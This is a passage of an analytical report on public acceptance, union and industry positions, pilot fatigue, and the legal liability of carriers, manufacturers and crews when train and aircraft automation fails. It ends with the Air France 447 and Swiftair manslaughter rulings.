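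Respondents seem to have cared more about staff aboard than about a driver. They rated the importance of staff at 3.8 out of 5, higher than their worry about cyberattacks at 3.55, although Lo and colleagues call cyberattacks the main concern. In earlier studies that Lo's team reviewed, passengers feared being left alone during an assault or a medical emergency. An attendant can help with both without overriding the train. In one of those studies, by Fraszczyk and Mulley (2017), 60% of participants wanted trains to keep a driver's cabin even if it had no use, apparently for reassurance.

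Lo and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predicted people's answers. In the table, an odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of giving the answer were half as high, after allowing for the other factors in the model.

| Characteristic | Answer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One point more apprehensive about autonomous trains | Intends to use them | 0.30 |
| Works in the rail industry | Intends to use them | 0.29 |
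| Lives in a city, compared with the countryside | Intends to use them | 1.96 |
| Unpaid volunteer, compared with the paid panel | Intends to use them | 0.53 |
| One point keener on having staff aboard | Prefers a higher grade | 0.59 |
| One point more worried about cyberattacks | Prefers a higher grade | 0.80 |
| Northern European, compared with Southern | Prefers a higher grade | 0.31 |

Support for introducing autonomous trains was the strongest predictor of intending to use them, with an odds ratio of 17.7, but this explains little because the two questions measure nearly the same opinion. The figures for rail workers and Northern Europeans are imprecise because each is based on only about 40 people.

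The gap between volunteers and the paid panel shows that the recruitment method changed the results. The sample was also 61% male, and men were less likely than women to prefer a human driver, so a balanced sample would probably have favoured drivers more. Nearly half the respondents lived in Southern Europe, and 44% took a train less than once a month or not at all.

Passengers already ride GoA4 metros in dozens of cities, whatever they might say in a survey. This doesn't necessarily mean they trust the trains, since some may have no other quick way to get to work.

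### Flying with one pilot or none

Passengers seem more worried about losing a pilot than a train driver. *Passengers reject single-pilot flights*, published by the Australian and International Pilots Association, reports a poll of 1,022 Australian adults. In the poll, 65% said they would feel much less safe with one pilot at the controls instead of two or more, 24% said a little less safe, and only 2% said safer.

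If the sample was random, the sampling error on the combined 89% would be only about two points. The wording matters more, because asking about one pilot "instead of two or more" presents the change as the loss of a safeguard, so many people were unlikely to feel safer. The question also measures how people feel about a flight, and some of them might still take it if it were cheap or convenient.

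Polls about flying with no pilot aboard give similar results. In Fortune (2024), the head of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, cited a survey in which nearly 80% of US adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. In another survey, for the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), 76% said they would not feel comfortable without a pilot on board. Unions commissioned both surveys and had an interest in the answers. They could choose the questions and leave unfavorable results unpublished.

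Self-selected polls are even weaker evidence. AVweb's *Last Week's Poll Results* reported that more than 70% of respondents would not fly on an airliner with only one pilot seat occupied. The respondents were readers of an aviation news site, and many are probably pilots.

Academic researchers have found that passengers are cautious about single-pilot flights but do not reject them outright. In Greece, Kioulepoglou and Makris (2023), in *Single Pilot Operations and Public Acceptance*, found no sign that such flights would fail in the market. Their companion study, *Factors Affecting Passengers’ Acceptance of Single Pilot Operations* (2023), identified the main influences on acceptance as the airline's reputation, passengers' knowledge of the safety evidence and a record of successful flights. Price and flight length also mattered. These results suggest that a good record could change opinion,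 but regulators would have to allow single-pilot flights before airlines could build one.

### The unions' case for two pilots

The unions' international campaign is called "Safety Starts With 2". According to the ITF's campaign page, dated 30 November 2026, each pilot checks the other's decisions and can take over if the other falls ill. The campaign also argues that first officers learn to be captains by sitting beside one. An airline that flew with one pilot would need another way to give new captains that experience. Bainbridge had a similar worry about automated plants that relied on former manual operators.

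ITF openly argues for protecting jobs as well as safety. It warns that cuts could spread from the cockpit to "the cabin, the ramp, the tower", and says that keeping two pilots also protects cabin crew, ground staff, controllers and engineers. A union can want to protect jobs and still be right about safety, and pilots share the risk with their passengers. But ITF overstates the evidence when it says that decades of research show the risks outweigh any economic benefit, because EASA's study of reduced crews covered current cockpits, not the equipment manufacturers plan to add.

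The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' associations, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, in 2025. They ask that AI only offer pilots options, with an explanation of how it selected them and how confident it is in each. The pilot would choose an option, if any, and start the action. They also ask that pilots be able to override any automation that acts on an AI system's output.

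The rule about options suits decisions that can wait, such as choosing a diversion airport. It would work poorly in an emergency with only seconds to act, and it would prevent a learned system from landing an aircraft whose pilot had collapsed. ECA and IFALPA make a stronger argument about shared decisions. They warn that if it is unclear whether the pilot or the system is liable, pilots may choose the action that protects them from blame instead of the safest one.

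They also want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system, and they think "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, are unsuitable for aircraft. Applied strictly, that would exclude most neural networks. Under its learning assurance approach, EASA would accept some of them based on evidence about their data and performance.

Pilots' data give the unions bargaining power because developers may want recordings of ordinary flights to train their systems. In one paper, ECA and IFALPA insist that pilots consent collectively and receive a share of any commercial benefit, but elsewhere in it they say that manufacturers must not use the data commercially at all. They also want eye tracking and heart monitoring to be voluntary and never used for surveillance. That protects pilots' privacy, but if a lone pilot declined monitoring and fell ill, the aircraft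 might not detect it.

### What manufacturers and airlines want

Airlines mainly argue that smaller crews would lower costs and ease pilot shortages, according to Whitley. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Under eMCO, a crew of two could cover some flights that now need three.

Average pay for a first-year first officer at American regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. At the 2024 rate, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year needs about $280,000 of first-officer pay, before training and benefits. Experienced pilots at large airlines earn much more. But GAO also found that the supply of pilots had been recovering, so the argument from shortages is weaker than it was in 2022.

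Manufacturers could charge more for an aircraft that needs fewer pilots. They also have a safety argument, since automation can prevent some human mistakes. The better accident record of jets with flight-envelope protection suggests as much. But this argument supports adding automation to a two-pilot cockpit at least as well as it supports removing a pilot.

Airbus's public position is more cautious than the unions' campaign might suggest. When it finished its automatic take-off tests in 2020, it said pilots would remain at the heart of operations and that autonomous technology would free them to concentrate on strategic decisions. That statement does not settle whether two pilots must be awake throughout the flight.

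### What tired pilots show

Between 4 August and 7 September 2026, about 7,200 pilots in 32 countries answered an online survey that the consultancy Baines Simmons ran for ECA. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) states that 76.8% reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A microsleep usually means a few seconds of sleep, but according to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026), the question combined brief unintended sleep with head nodding and difficulty staying alert. The answers therefore do not show how many pilots slept.

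| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Flew while too fatigued to work at least once in three months | 52% |
| Usually or always lacked enough time off between duties | 38.8% |
| Usually report fatigue when it makes them unfit to fly | 37.2% |
| Usually fly without reporting it | 24.2% |
| Trust their airline's system for reporting fatigue | 11.9% |

The 76.8% figure also sounds more alarming because it covers four weeks rather than a single day. If every pilot worked 12 days in those four weeks and ran the same risk each day, it would mean having trouble staying awake on about one working day in nine.

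The pilots chose whether to take part, and tired pilots had more reason to. An earlier London School of Economics (LSE) survey had almost the same number of respondents, about 14% of Europe's commercial pilots. If the 2026 sample was a similar share, the 76.8% of respondents who had trouble staying awake were about 11% of all pilots. The true proportion could range from 11%, if nobody else had trouble staying awake, to 97%, if everybody else did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot narrow it down further.

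Repeating the survey does not solve this problem. ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) gave almost identical results three years earlier, with 75% reporting microsleeps and 12% trusting the reporting system. The same kinds of pilots may have answered both times.

Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more reliable, provided that tired pilots were about equally likely to respond at every type of airline. According to Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, 34.1% of pilots at low-cost airlines reported five or more episodes in four weeks, compared with 19.6% at network airlines. Leff also cites a 2020 European field study that followed 392 aircrew with sleep diaries and wrist monitors. It estimated the chance of high fatigue at the start of descent at 15% on daytime duties and 34% on night duties. This is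 better evidence about fatigue because it did not depend on pilots remembering the past month.

Unions can use the fatigue survey to argue for a second pilot, who can keep watch if the first nods off. A lone pilot who dozed for 1% of a night cruise would leave the aircraft unwatched for that time. If two such pilots dozed at unrelated times, both would be asleep for only 0.01% of the cruise. But two pilots have often worked the same hours, so they may get tired together. If the second is also asleep for a fifth of the time that the first is asleep, the aircraft is unwatched for 0.2% of the cruise, and the second pilot helps much less than if they dozed at unrelated times.

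Supporters of automation can reply that drowsy people make poor monitors, and that a planned sleep during the cruise is better than an accidental one. A planned sleep would help the resting pilot but leave the other alone, and some captains in EASA's experiment thought they had dozed off while alone. With present equipment, the survey therefore supports keeping a second pilot more than it supports removing one.

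The survey does not measure safety, however. If pilots often struggle to stay awake, accidents may remain rare because of the autopilot, the other pilot or the long stretches of cruise in which nothing goes wrong, but the answers cannot show which. ECA uses the results to ask for better protection for pilots who report fatigue and closer oversight of airlines, which would help whichever side is right about crew size.

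### How much trust and jobs explain

Passenger trust cannot fully explain why airliners have two pilots, because cargo airliners, which carry no passengers, have two as well. Cargo pilots also have unions, but labour interests do not explain why the FAA required a second pilot on Citation jets, since pilots' groups wanted pilots to be able to keep flying them alone.

Public opinion has not stopped GoA4 metros from spreading, but it may be one reason some of them still carry attendants, since passengers want someone to turn to. Main lines still lack approved equipment to watch the track, so most would need a driver even if every passenger were happy to travel without one.

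Politics could matter more once the technology improves. ALPA (2025) publicised a letter in which American senators from both parties asked the FAA to oppose eMCO and defend a worldwide minimum of two pilots. If regulators made that minimum a fixed rule, they would prohibit single-pilot flights even if a manufacturer proved that its new cockpit was safe with one pilot.

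## Liability rules for carriers, manufacturers and crews

When automation fails and nobody overrides it, injured passengers rarely have to prove that the driver or pilot should have stepped in. International rules make the airline or railway pay first, mostly without proof of fault. The missed override matters more afterwards, when the carrier and the manufacturer divide the loss or a prosecutor considers charges.

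### Final authority in the cockpit and on the railway

Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules of the air, gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. It also makes that pilot responsible for following the rules, whether or not the pilot is handling the controls, so engaging the autopilot does not transfer the responsibility.

American law is similar. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain in writing if the FAA asks. On airline flights, the pilot in command is also responsible for the safety of everyone aboard and has full control over the rest of the crew (Code of Federal Regulations,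 2014).

The captain of an Airbus has final legal authority over the flight but cannot override the aircraft's envelope protection in normal operation.

Railways have no exact equivalent, because they divide authority between train crews and control rooms. A driver can always stop but usually needs a signal or a controller's permission to go. The rulebook that many American freight railroads share makes the conductor and the engineer responsible for their train's safety, within the limits of their permission to move. European law makes train companies and infrastructure managers responsible for the safe operation of their own parts of the system. GoA4 trains run without onboard staff, so nobody aboard can take the driver's share of responsibility.

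### When a power to override becomes a duty

A pilot's duty to override the autopilot comes from the general requirement to take reasonable care, and none of these rules requires the pilot to disconnect it whenever it makes a mistake. Doing nothing is negligent if the autopilot is flying towards a mountain and the pilot sees this with a minute to spare, but it may be what most competent pilots would have done if a hidden fault left them two seconds. A court therefore has to consider what the pilot could have noticed, how long they had, and what their training had prepared them for. American rules also prohibit careless or reckless flying, so the FAA can act against a pilot's licence even if nobody is hurt.

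Sometimes the crew's duty is to follow the automation. European rules now require pilots to obey a collision-avoidance command even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. At Überlingen, the Tupolev crew followed the controller instead.

American courts often explain reasonable care with the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose a manufacturer could add a check that compares two sensors on every aircraft in a fleet for $10 million, and that without it there is a 5% chance of a $600 million accident over the fleet's life. The expected loss is $30 million, so if the check would prevent every such accident, leaving it out is negligent. If it would prevent only a quarter of them, it would save $7.5 million on average, which is less than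 its cost, and leaving it out would not be negligent under the formula.

The formula is harder to apply to a person supervising automation. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that if a system works from patterns no person can perceive, the burden of checking its output is effectively infinite, so a person who fails to check it should not be considered negligent. Htin wants the law to put the duty on employers instead, requiring them to train people for the automation's failures as well as its normal use. One of Htin's examples is Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021 after an autothrottle malfunction that the pilots did not notice for several minutes.

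That proposal is not current law, and it fits some accidents better than others. Uneven thrust shows on the engine instruments, so checking for it was a small burden. The argument works better for the 737 MAX crews, whose manuals did not mention the system that pushed the nose down. Courts can already consider both facts under ordinary negligence law.

A negligent pilot or driver seldom pays the victims, because the employer is generally liable for what its staff do at work, and it has insurance.

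### Criminal liability

Insurance can cover compensation, but it cannot keep a convicted person out of prison. Criminal law differs more between countries than the rules on compensation do. In England, a pilot or driver is guilty of manslaughter by negligence only if the negligence is gross, and a company can commit corporate manslaughter if its senior managers organised its work badly enough. In Germany, ordinary carelessness that causes a death can be a crime. Only people can commit crimes there, though companies can be fined under separate rules. So a German prosecutor investigating a missed override can charge the pilot, or individual engineers and managers, but not the manufacturer.

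A prosecutor has to prove more than a claimant does. The court has to be sure that a careful pilot would have acted sooner and that doing so would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when the margin is a second or two.

### What carriers owe passengers

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs most international flights, and European law extends its rules to domestic flights by European airlines. Under Article 17, the airline is liable if an accident on board, or while passengers are getting on or off, kills or injures a passenger. Article 21 divides the compensation into two layers.

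The first covers proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR) per passenger, a limit that has been in force since 28 December 2024 and is worth a little over $200,000. The SDR is a unit that the International Monetary Fund values from a basket of currencies. Up to this limit, the airline is liable even if it proves that it was not at fault, though a court can reduce the award if the passenger's negligence contributed to the loss.

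Above the limit, the airline's liability is uncapped, but it does not have to pay if it proves that neither it nor its staff were negligent, or that the damage was solely someone else's fault. The airline, not the passenger, therefore has the burden of proof on whether the pilot's failure to take over was negligent.

For international rail journeys, an agreement known as CIV makes the carrier liable for deaths and injuries in accidents arising from the operation of the railway. EU law applies the same liability rules to many domestic journeys. The carrier is not liable if the cause lay outside the railway and it could not have avoided the accident with proper care. A failed signal or braking computer does not excuse the carrier, because it is part of running the railway. CIV also treats the infrastructure manager as working for the carrier, so the carrier cannot tell injured passengers to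 sue the track owner instead. Countries may cap the compensation at no less than 175,000 SDR per passenger.

Metros mostly fall under national law rather than these rules. Germany, for instance, makes railway operators, including metro operators, strictly liable for deaths and injuries up to a cap, except in cases of force majeure. A passenger hurt on a driverless train there has much the same claim as one hurt on a train with a driver.

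### When a product is defective

Passengers can also claim against the manufacturer. American product liability is mostly state law and commonly recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is an error in how a particular item was made. A design defect affects every item made to that design, and in many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A failure to warn is the omission of instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If an autothrottle relies on one altimeter, a passenger could claim that the design is defective, and could also claim failure to warn if the manual does not mention that reliance.

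*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, whether engineers wrote its rules or trained it on data, so it applies to both today's autopilots and future learned systems. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, other products it will work with, and any ability to keep learning after sale. For equipment meant to prevent harm, such as ATP, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

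Under the European Union's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes reasonable human failings, such as a machinery operator losing concentration. A manufacturer that relies on a pilot to notice a fault within seconds, after years of the system working, will therefore struggle to argue that a slow reaction was unforeseeable.

Article 13 is the most important provision for passengers. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. A pilot who fails to override counts as a third party in a passenger's claim, so the manufacturer must still compensate the passenger in full. If the pilot is injured, the pilot's own fault can reduce the pilot's claim.

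Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that the law required the feature that caused the damage. A regulator's approval of the feature is not enough for this defence. They can also show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. This "development risk" defence could help the maker of a neural network, because the network's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs are hard to predict. But a maker who knew that the network was untested on wet rails could hardly claim that a failure in those conditions was impossible to discover.

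Under the new directive, a manufacturer that can still send updates remains liable for defects in the software under its control, including defects that appear later. This largely answers Htin's objection that strict liability suits fixed products and not systems that change after sale.

### Getting hold of the evidence

A passenger cannot inspect an aircraft's software. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of the manufacturer's relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. For a learned system, the evidence could include the records of data and testing that EASA wants developers to keep. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of this in certain situations:

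| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer does not disclose evidence it has to disclose | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

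The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. For the last one, the claimant has to show that what they want presumed is likely, although Htin describes technical complexity as if it were enough. According to the preamble, a product without legally required data logging counts as breaking a safety rule. Airliners already carry flight recorders, so missing records are more likely to matter for equipment that hasn't traditionally had them.

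### Old vehicles and late laws

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which left products first sold on that day outside both the old and new rules, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. On the usual reading of EU law, the date applies to each individual aircraft or train, not to the model, so a jet delivered in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules.

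Claims under either directive generally expire ten years after the product reached the market. Airliners and trains often run for 25 years or more, so for most of that time passengers have no claim against the manufacturer under the directives. They can still claim from the carrier or sue for negligence under national law. A major upgrade can restart the ten-year period. For example, adding automatic take-off to a 15-year-old jet may count as a "substantial modification" if the original risk assessment did not foresee the change and it creates a new hazard or raises the risk. An airline that made such a change without the manufacturer's consent would itself be liable as a manufacturer.

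EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only Hungary had finished and that 13 countries, including France, where Airbus has its headquarters, had made no significant progress. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but its government had not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

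A private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until their country has put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline for doing so, its courts must apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions also differ, although the directive is supposed to prevent this. Finland's draft leaves out the development risk defence, so the maker of a neural network could not use it there. Faegre Drinker also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the last presumption in the table, which would make that presumption easier to use.

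### The AI Act and the directive that the EU dropped

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge should be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not apply directly to airliners or main-line trains, although it seems to describe a legal requirement for an override.

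The AI Act leaves most of the transport sector to its own laws. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes new rules under those laws for AI that performs a safety function. EASA's unfinished proposal of November 2025 is meant to do this for aviation. Metros are outside the EU's main rail equipment law, so they depend largely on national safety rules. The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, which excludes most of today's autopilots and ATO. So the Act is not currently the reason drivers and pilots can override their machines.

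The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have helped people who sue for negligence by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume a link between someone's fault and what the AI did. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, about the gaps that the withdrawal left.

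Those gaps matter less to passengers than to most people harmed by AI, because passengers can claim from the carrier without proving fault and from the manufacturer under the new product rules. People on the ground who are hit by an aircraft have no contract with the airline and no claim under the Montreal Convention, so their rights depend more on national law.

### An automatic take-off goes wrong

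In this invented example, a German airline receives a new jet in January 2027, with a system that raises the nose automatically at take-off. On a flight from Munich to London, an airspeed sensor reads too high, and the system raises the nose before the wings can lift the aircraft. A warning sounds at once. The pilot takes control four seconds later, after the aircraft has travelled about 260 metres at 65 metres per second, and it runs off the end of the runway. Simulator tests suggest that taking control within two seconds would have prevented the accident.

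Twenty passengers are injured. Ten have losses of 100,000 SDR each and ten have losses of 500,000 SDR each.

| Airline's liability | Ten smaller claims (SDR) | Ten larger claims (SDR) | Total (SDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed without fault | 1,000,000 | 1,518,800 | 2,518,800 |
| Owed unless the airline disproves negligence | 0 | 3,481,200 | 3,481,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 6,000,000 |

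The airline's insurer pays the passengers first. To avoid the second layer, the airline would have to prove that four seconds was a reasonable time to react. It has a decent argument, because people in Jing and colleagues' train experiment took about 2.8 seconds to respond to the most urgent warning even though they had been told to stay focused. But the airline bears the burden of proof, and the tests show that a faster pilot would have prevented the accident, so its insurer may well settle for the full 6 million.

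The passengers could also claim from the aircraft's manufacturer. The system obviously malfunctioned in normal use, so a court would presume a defect, and the manufacturer could not reduce the passengers' compensation by blaming the pilot. The passengers cannot collect twice for the same loss, and claiming from the airline is usually quicker.

The pilot's four seconds matter most when the airline's insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. The Montreal Convention allows this, and national law determines each party's share. If a court held the manufacturer 75% responsible and the airline 25%, the manufacturer would bear 4.5 million SDR and the airline 1.5 million. The purchase contract could change that split, because aircraft makers commonly limit what their customers can claim from them, but it cannot limit passengers' claims.

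The manufacturer might then claim against the company that made the sensor. That company has a defence if the defect was in the aircraft's design, for example because the take-off system relied on one sensor with nothing to check it against. The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself, so the airline relies on its own insurance for the damaged aircraft unless its contract provides otherwise.

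A German prosecutor could investigate the pilot for negligently causing injury, but a four-second reaction to a surprise is a weak basis for a conviction. If the pilot was hurt, workplace accident insurance would normally pay. If the pilot's delay was negligent, a court could reduce any damages owed by the manufacturer.

### Changing one fact at a time

In each of these versions, the airline still owes the first 2,518,800 SDR, whatever anyone in the cockpit did.

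| Change | Can the airline avoid the second layer? | Who probably bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No warning sounds | Probably, if it maintained the sensor properly | Manufacturer |
| The airline skipped the recommended training | No, if training would have helped | Shared, with more on the airline |
| The manufacturer never described the failure | Probably | Manufacturer |
| No pilot is aboard | Probably, if its other staff were careful | Manufacturer |

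Without a warning, the pilot had almost no chance of understanding the problem in four seconds. If the airline also maintained the sensor properly, it can probably disprove negligence. The ten passengers with larger losses would then have to seek the remaining 348,120 SDR each from the manufacturer. They would probably get it, but later and after a dispute with a second party.

When a pilot has not been trained for a failure, the airline's fault depends on what the manufacturer told it. If the manufacturer recommended simulator practice for the failure and the airline skipped it to save money, the airline is at fault even if the pilot did as well as an untrained person could. The manufacturer would still be liable to the passengers, because recommending training does not repair a defective design. If the manufacturer never told airlines that the failure could happen, as with the altimeter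 on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the airline could not have trained its pilots for it.

If an aircraft has no pilot aboard, a claim cannot rest on a slow reaction in the cockpit. Pilotless flights need special authorisation from each country they fly over, and international rules for remotely piloted aircraft put the pilot in command on the ground. If that pilot works for the airline and was supervising six aircraft at once, the airline may have been negligent in giving them too much to watch. If the aircraft was meant to take off by itself, the manufacturer cannot blame anyone else's reaction. According to the preamble to the European Union's product liability directive, a product that relies on an internet connection can be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. A court could reason the same way about a lost radio link to the ground.

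If a pilot can override the system, the manufacturer may be able to pass part of the loss to the airline after an accident. This gives the manufacturer a financial reason to keep an override even where it adds little safety. An airline might prefer to remove the pilot, which would save wages and remove one source of negligence it is liable for.

It is unclear how strongly liability influences design, because insurers spread the cost of an accident over many airlines and years. In *Failsafe?*, a law thesis on cockpit automation, Hochman (2016) argued that the aviation industry had little motivation to fix the problems through better training and design, even under the threat of catastrophic lawsuits.

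## What courts have decided

French courts have tried Airbus and Air France twice over the crash of flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. A Paris criminal court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 17 April 2023, but the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them on 21 May 2026. Both courts found the companies negligent but disagreed about whether the negligence had caused the deaths.

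### Air France 447: the acquittal

Under French law, a company can be guilty of manslaughter through ordinary carelessness, even if it only helped create the situation in which people died. An individual whose role was that indirect is guilty only if they deliberately broke a safety rule or committed an especially serious fault. Companies are therefore easier to convict than their managers. In both cases, the link between the fault and the death must be certain.

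At the first trial, Judge Sylvie Daunis found that Airbus had been negligent in four ways and Air France in one, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). Airbus's faults included not ordering the replacement of a type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and not combining different airlines' reports to see the wider pattern. Its cockpit display also gave the pilots less detail than the aircraft sent to engineers on the ground. Air France had not reminded its pilots of the earlier incidents. Firstpost's *Court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* reports two faults by the airline, both in how it distributed a note about the probes.

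None of this was enough for a conviction. The judge said "a probable causal link isn't sufficient", and the prosecutors themselves had concluded they could not establish blame. Both companies still owed civil compensation.

A court will almost never convict for poor training if it requires certainty that better training would have saved the aircraft. Other crews had kept control after losing their speed readings. If better training would have halved the risk of losing control, it would have prevented half of such crashes, but nobody could say whether flight 447 was in that half. Even if training had cut the risk by 90%, a better-trained crew might still have crashed.

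### Air France 447: the conviction

The Court of Appeal asked whether the companies' negligence had certainly helped to put the crew in a situation they could not handle. It found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that led to the deaths, according to its own summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, *Les fautes retenues*, 2026).

| Company | Fault | Why it mattered, according to the court |
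|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit display did not explain where the failure came from | A general message in the first seconds would have helped the crew react properly |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure | Experts said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | It classed the probe failure as "major" instead of "hazardous" | The higher class would have let EASA order changes to procedures and training, and could have grounded the aircraft |
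| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines | Airlines could have prepared their pilots sooner |
| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable | The crew could not respond to the failure they met |
| Air France | It made poor use of its own crews' incident reports from 2008 and 2009 | Pilots did not receive information they needed |

Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash, so any fault of its own had not caused the deaths. The court said the evidence did not support this argument. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this reasoning, a person's mistake does not excuse whoever was responsible for preparing them if poor preparation made the mistake more likely.

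The court did not rule out pilot error, but it considered the pilots unprepared for an "extremely complex failure", and Madec said that "nothing can be held against them". The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash.

The gaps in the co-pilots' training are strong evidence that the companies contributed to the crash. "Solely" is harder to defend if it refers to causes, because the crew's actions stalled the aircraft. It makes more sense if it refers to blame, since a pilot's error can help cause a crash without being the pilot's fault. Either way, a conviction did not require the companies to be the only cause.

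In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French airline pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, reads the ruling more narrowly, as affirming that the crash "cannot be reduced to an isolated human error". This reading is easier to reconcile with the BEA's findings. Analysts quoted in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) did not expect the judgment to change regulators' views of the accident.

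The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each of the 228 people who died. The criminal case mattered to the families mostly for its finding of guilt. Air France had paid them €17,500 per victim in 2009, according to DW, and some later settled for undisclosed amounts. The head of the main victims' association said justice had been done, but Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reported that the head of a Brazilian association was not satisfied.

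Both companies announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) says the conviction contradicts the 2019 decision to drop the case, the prosecutors' earlier position and the 2023 acquittal. It does not mention that prosecutors asked for a conviction at the second trial. Air France pointed out that French judges had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*.

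The Cour de cassation reviews questions of law without rehearing the evidence, but it can quash the judgment and send the case back for a third trial. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the convictions were not final. The companies will probably challenge the inference from "certainly contributed to the situation" to "certainly caused the deaths", because the outcome of both trials depended on it.

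### Swiftair and the crew of Air Algérie 5017

On 28 September 2026, the Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair, the Spanish airline that operated Air Algérie flight 5017, of involuntary manslaughter. In 2014, the aircraft slowly lost speed and stalled, and the crew did not correct it. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that the court found that negligence in the crew's training had "contributed with certainty" to the accident. The court imposed the maximum fine, again €225,000.

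Prosecutors had asked for that fine at a trial in March, citing insufficient training, while the defence sought an acquittal (Studio Tamani's *Crash du vol Air Algérie AH5017 au Mali* (2026)). Suzanne Aillot, vice-president of a victims' association, told reporters that Swiftair had tried to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing. She was an opponent in the case, so she may not have described the defence fairly.

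Blaming the pilots is a risky defence for an airline charged with failing to train them, because the worse their response looks, the easier it is for prosecutors to argue that they were never taught a better one. But well-trained crews also make mistakes, and the faulty voice recorder left this crew's reactions partly unexplained. The court's certainty therefore rests on less evidence about the crew than in the Air France case, where the recordings survived.

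Spain had already dismissed the case against Swiftair over the AH5017 crash. Swiftair argued that the French proceedings had not taken the dismissal into account, but the court rejected the argument. The airline also asked more than once for the EU's Court of Justice to consider whether France could try it, according to ch-aviation's *Spain's Swiftair faces backlash from AH5017 crash victims*. EU law generally prevents two member states from prosecuting the same defendant for the same acts, but a dismissal bars a second prosecution only if it finally ends the case after a proper examination of the evidence. France had an interest in the case because 54 of the 116 people killed were French.

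The judgment is from a court of first instance. When Leral.net's *Crash du vol Ouagadougou-Alger en 2014* (2026) reported the conviction the next day, it was not clear whether Swiftair would appeal.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

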